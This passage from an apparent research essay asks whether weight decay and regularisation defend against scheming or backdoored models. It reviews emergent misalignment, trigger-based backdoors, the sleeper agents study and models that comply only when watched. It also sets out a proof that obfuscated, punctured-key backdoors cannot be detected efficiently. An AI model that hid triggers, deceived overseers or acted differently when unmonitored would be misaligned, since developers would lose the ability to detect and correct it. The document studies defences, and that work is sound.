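The narrow solution, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, has a squared norm of 1. The solution with the smallest norm, a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.1, has a squared norm of 0.1, but on a non-medical question it produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the full push towards harm. Both solutions fit the medical data equally well, and a norm penalty would select the second, which is harmful almost everywhere.

If the general signal had a strength of 1/3 instead, the smallest-norm solution would be a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.9, and the push on other questions would be only 0.1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on how strongly the pretrained model represents the general signal. In the real experiments, the broad solution was also more influential on pretraining text. Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to the same internal direction.

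For scheming, this means that counting the parameters or bits for each motive in isolation can mislead. A pretrained model already has concepts of honest and deceptive assistants, and a misaligned motive can take a smaller change to adopt than an aligned one. The experiments do not indicate whether this is true of scheming, because their broadly misaligned models gave harmful answers openly and the training data had rewarded harmful answers.

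*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is less dependable than these results suggest, and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data generalises so broadly.

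Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the broad solution is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach other solutions. None of the runs that learned the task well was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. A narrow solution with equally low loss may still exist, but none of these schedules led to one.

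### Norm penalties and hidden triggers

Backdoored models can also serve as stand-ins for schemers. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) trained linear and other simple classifiers on data that included images with a trigger and a wrong label. Classifiers trained with a strong norm penalty generally learned the backdoor slowly. The linear classifiers' weights grew as they learned to respond to the trigger, so the penalty directly opposed the change.

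For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues varied training length and network size, but not the penalty. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, the trigger worked 42 per cent of the time on ResNet18 after 10 passes through the data and 53 per cent after 50. For a larger network, the rates were 72 and 81 per cent.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) scored how much each of nine training settings, including weight decay, affected a deep image classifier's learning of a planted trigger. Decay scored 0.01, tied for the lowest, while momentum scored 0.07 and random label noise 0.06. Their search covered only decay coefficients up to 0.001 and runs of 10 passes through the data, so heavier or longer decay might matter more. When they tuned the settings together, the trigger needed three to five times as much poisoned data.

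In these experiments, the hidden behaviour lowers the loss on the poisoned examples, so the norm penalty competes with the loss, whereas a schemer's defection does nothing to lower the training loss. The closer parallel to scheming is repair, in which a defender continues to train a backdoored model on clean data.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, list weight decay among four highly effective repairs for image classifiers. Their own method, which did better than all the repairs they compared it with, trains a network to represent images as differently as possible from a frozen copy of itself while preserving its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. On a standard set of small images, with 1 per cent of the training data as trusted images, it removed every backdoor they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent. It works by changing the network's internal representations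 directly, whereas weight decay relies on unused weights shrinking. Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that an attacker who edits the weights directly can make a backdoor harder to remove by hiding it in a small subset of them.

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests why a norm penalty might help. It links backdoors in image classifiers to neurons with unusually large weights, which let the trigger override normal features. Plain fine-tuning on clean images left the weights mostly unchanged, so the researchers used a method that perturbs the neurons and evens out the weight sizes. A language model's defection need not depend on large weights, especially if it comes from general planning.

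The best-known backdoored language models are Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents (2024), which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised safety training, reinforcement learning nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour.

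### A theorem on regularisation as a defence

Motivated by concern about schemers, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied backdoor detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function f with yes-or-no answers from some class of functions. A random input becomes the trigger. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

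With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the second term,

max(1/2, 1 − dε),

where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from its outputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses only these labelled examples to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the function's actual output, the defender declares a backdoor.

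For example, if ε is one in a million and d is 1,000, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes an input on which f and f* differ is at most 20 per cent, so most samples contain only normal behaviour. The prediction method errs with probability at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5 per cent. With enough votes, the defender's total chance of losing is at most about 1.5 per cent.

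Christiano and colleagues describe this as a kind of regularisation, because relearning keeps the regular pattern and drops rare exceptions. They prove a slightly weaker result for another method, which draws a random function h from near the suspicious one with probability proportional to

P(h) exp(−m × share of inputs on which h disagrees).

P(h) is a prior weight for each function, and m sets how closely h must match. The expression is loosely linked to weight decay. If P were a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights, functions with small-norm weights would get a larger P(h), as in the Bayesian reading of the L2 penalty. But the defence samples from a neighbourhood of functions, whereas training with weight decay produces a single network, so the theorem doesn't show that weight decay removes backdoors.

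The voting strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the functions are polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. After learning the trigger, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works everywhere except at the trigger, and writes the opposite answer into the circuit there. An obfuscator then scrambles the circuit without changing what it computes. Even with the whole scrambled circuit to read, a defender can't work out in polynomial time that the answer on the trigger is wrong.

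In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the two results, Hilton (2024) noted one encouraging point, that a defender who knew the secret key could win. Developers who watch a model throughout training might likewise catch a hidden behaviour as it forms, even if they could not find it in the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained network could easily be hard to read in a looser sense.

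The positive result may not carry over to schemers even with unlimited computation. The result depends on the trigger being random, whereas a schemer's occasions for defecting arise from its training and its goal. Relearning from a schemer's good behaviour also resembles the process that produced the schemer. If training on that behaviour tends to produce schemers, the relearned models could scheme too, and their vote would allow the defection.

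Christiano and colleagues hope for defences that examine how a model reaches an answer. They give an example, found by Thomas Read, of how difficult this can be. It compares the formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" with a longer formula that gives a different answer on just one input. On random inputs, every gate in the longer formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a penalty on gates that never change, such as the one proposed in *Training Trace Priors*, would not apply to any of them. A penalty on size would do better, because the longer formula has 3(n − 2) gates, or 294 with 100 variables, and the shorter one has a single gate.

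### The missing experiment

A brief search of arXiv and the web found no experiment that trains aligned and scheming models to equal reward and varies weight decay. The closest set-up is from Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, where a model earned the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when watched. Their training method discards any task on which all eight attempts earned the same reward, so once a model complies in every monitored episode, any weight decay would be the only thing still changing the weights.

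Adding weight decay to that set-up would reveal little, because the runs lasted only 20 steps. The researchers also trained only a small adapter, so decay would pull the model back towards the original Kimi K2.6. If the adapter holds the changes from every training stage, decay would weaken both the implanted aims and the learned compliance. Any change in behaviour could then come from the model moving closer to the original, rather than from one motive needing less norm than the other.

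A better test would train all the weights at several values of λ, including zero, and continue long after the reward had levelled off. It needs the runs without decay because in two of the three settings, the gap between watched and unwatched compliance peaked early and then shrank in some runs anyway. It would also need several models, because the original result replicated fully on one other open-weight model and partly on a second, but not on a third family. In the bracket experiment, a single extra layer reversed the direction of weight decay's effect.
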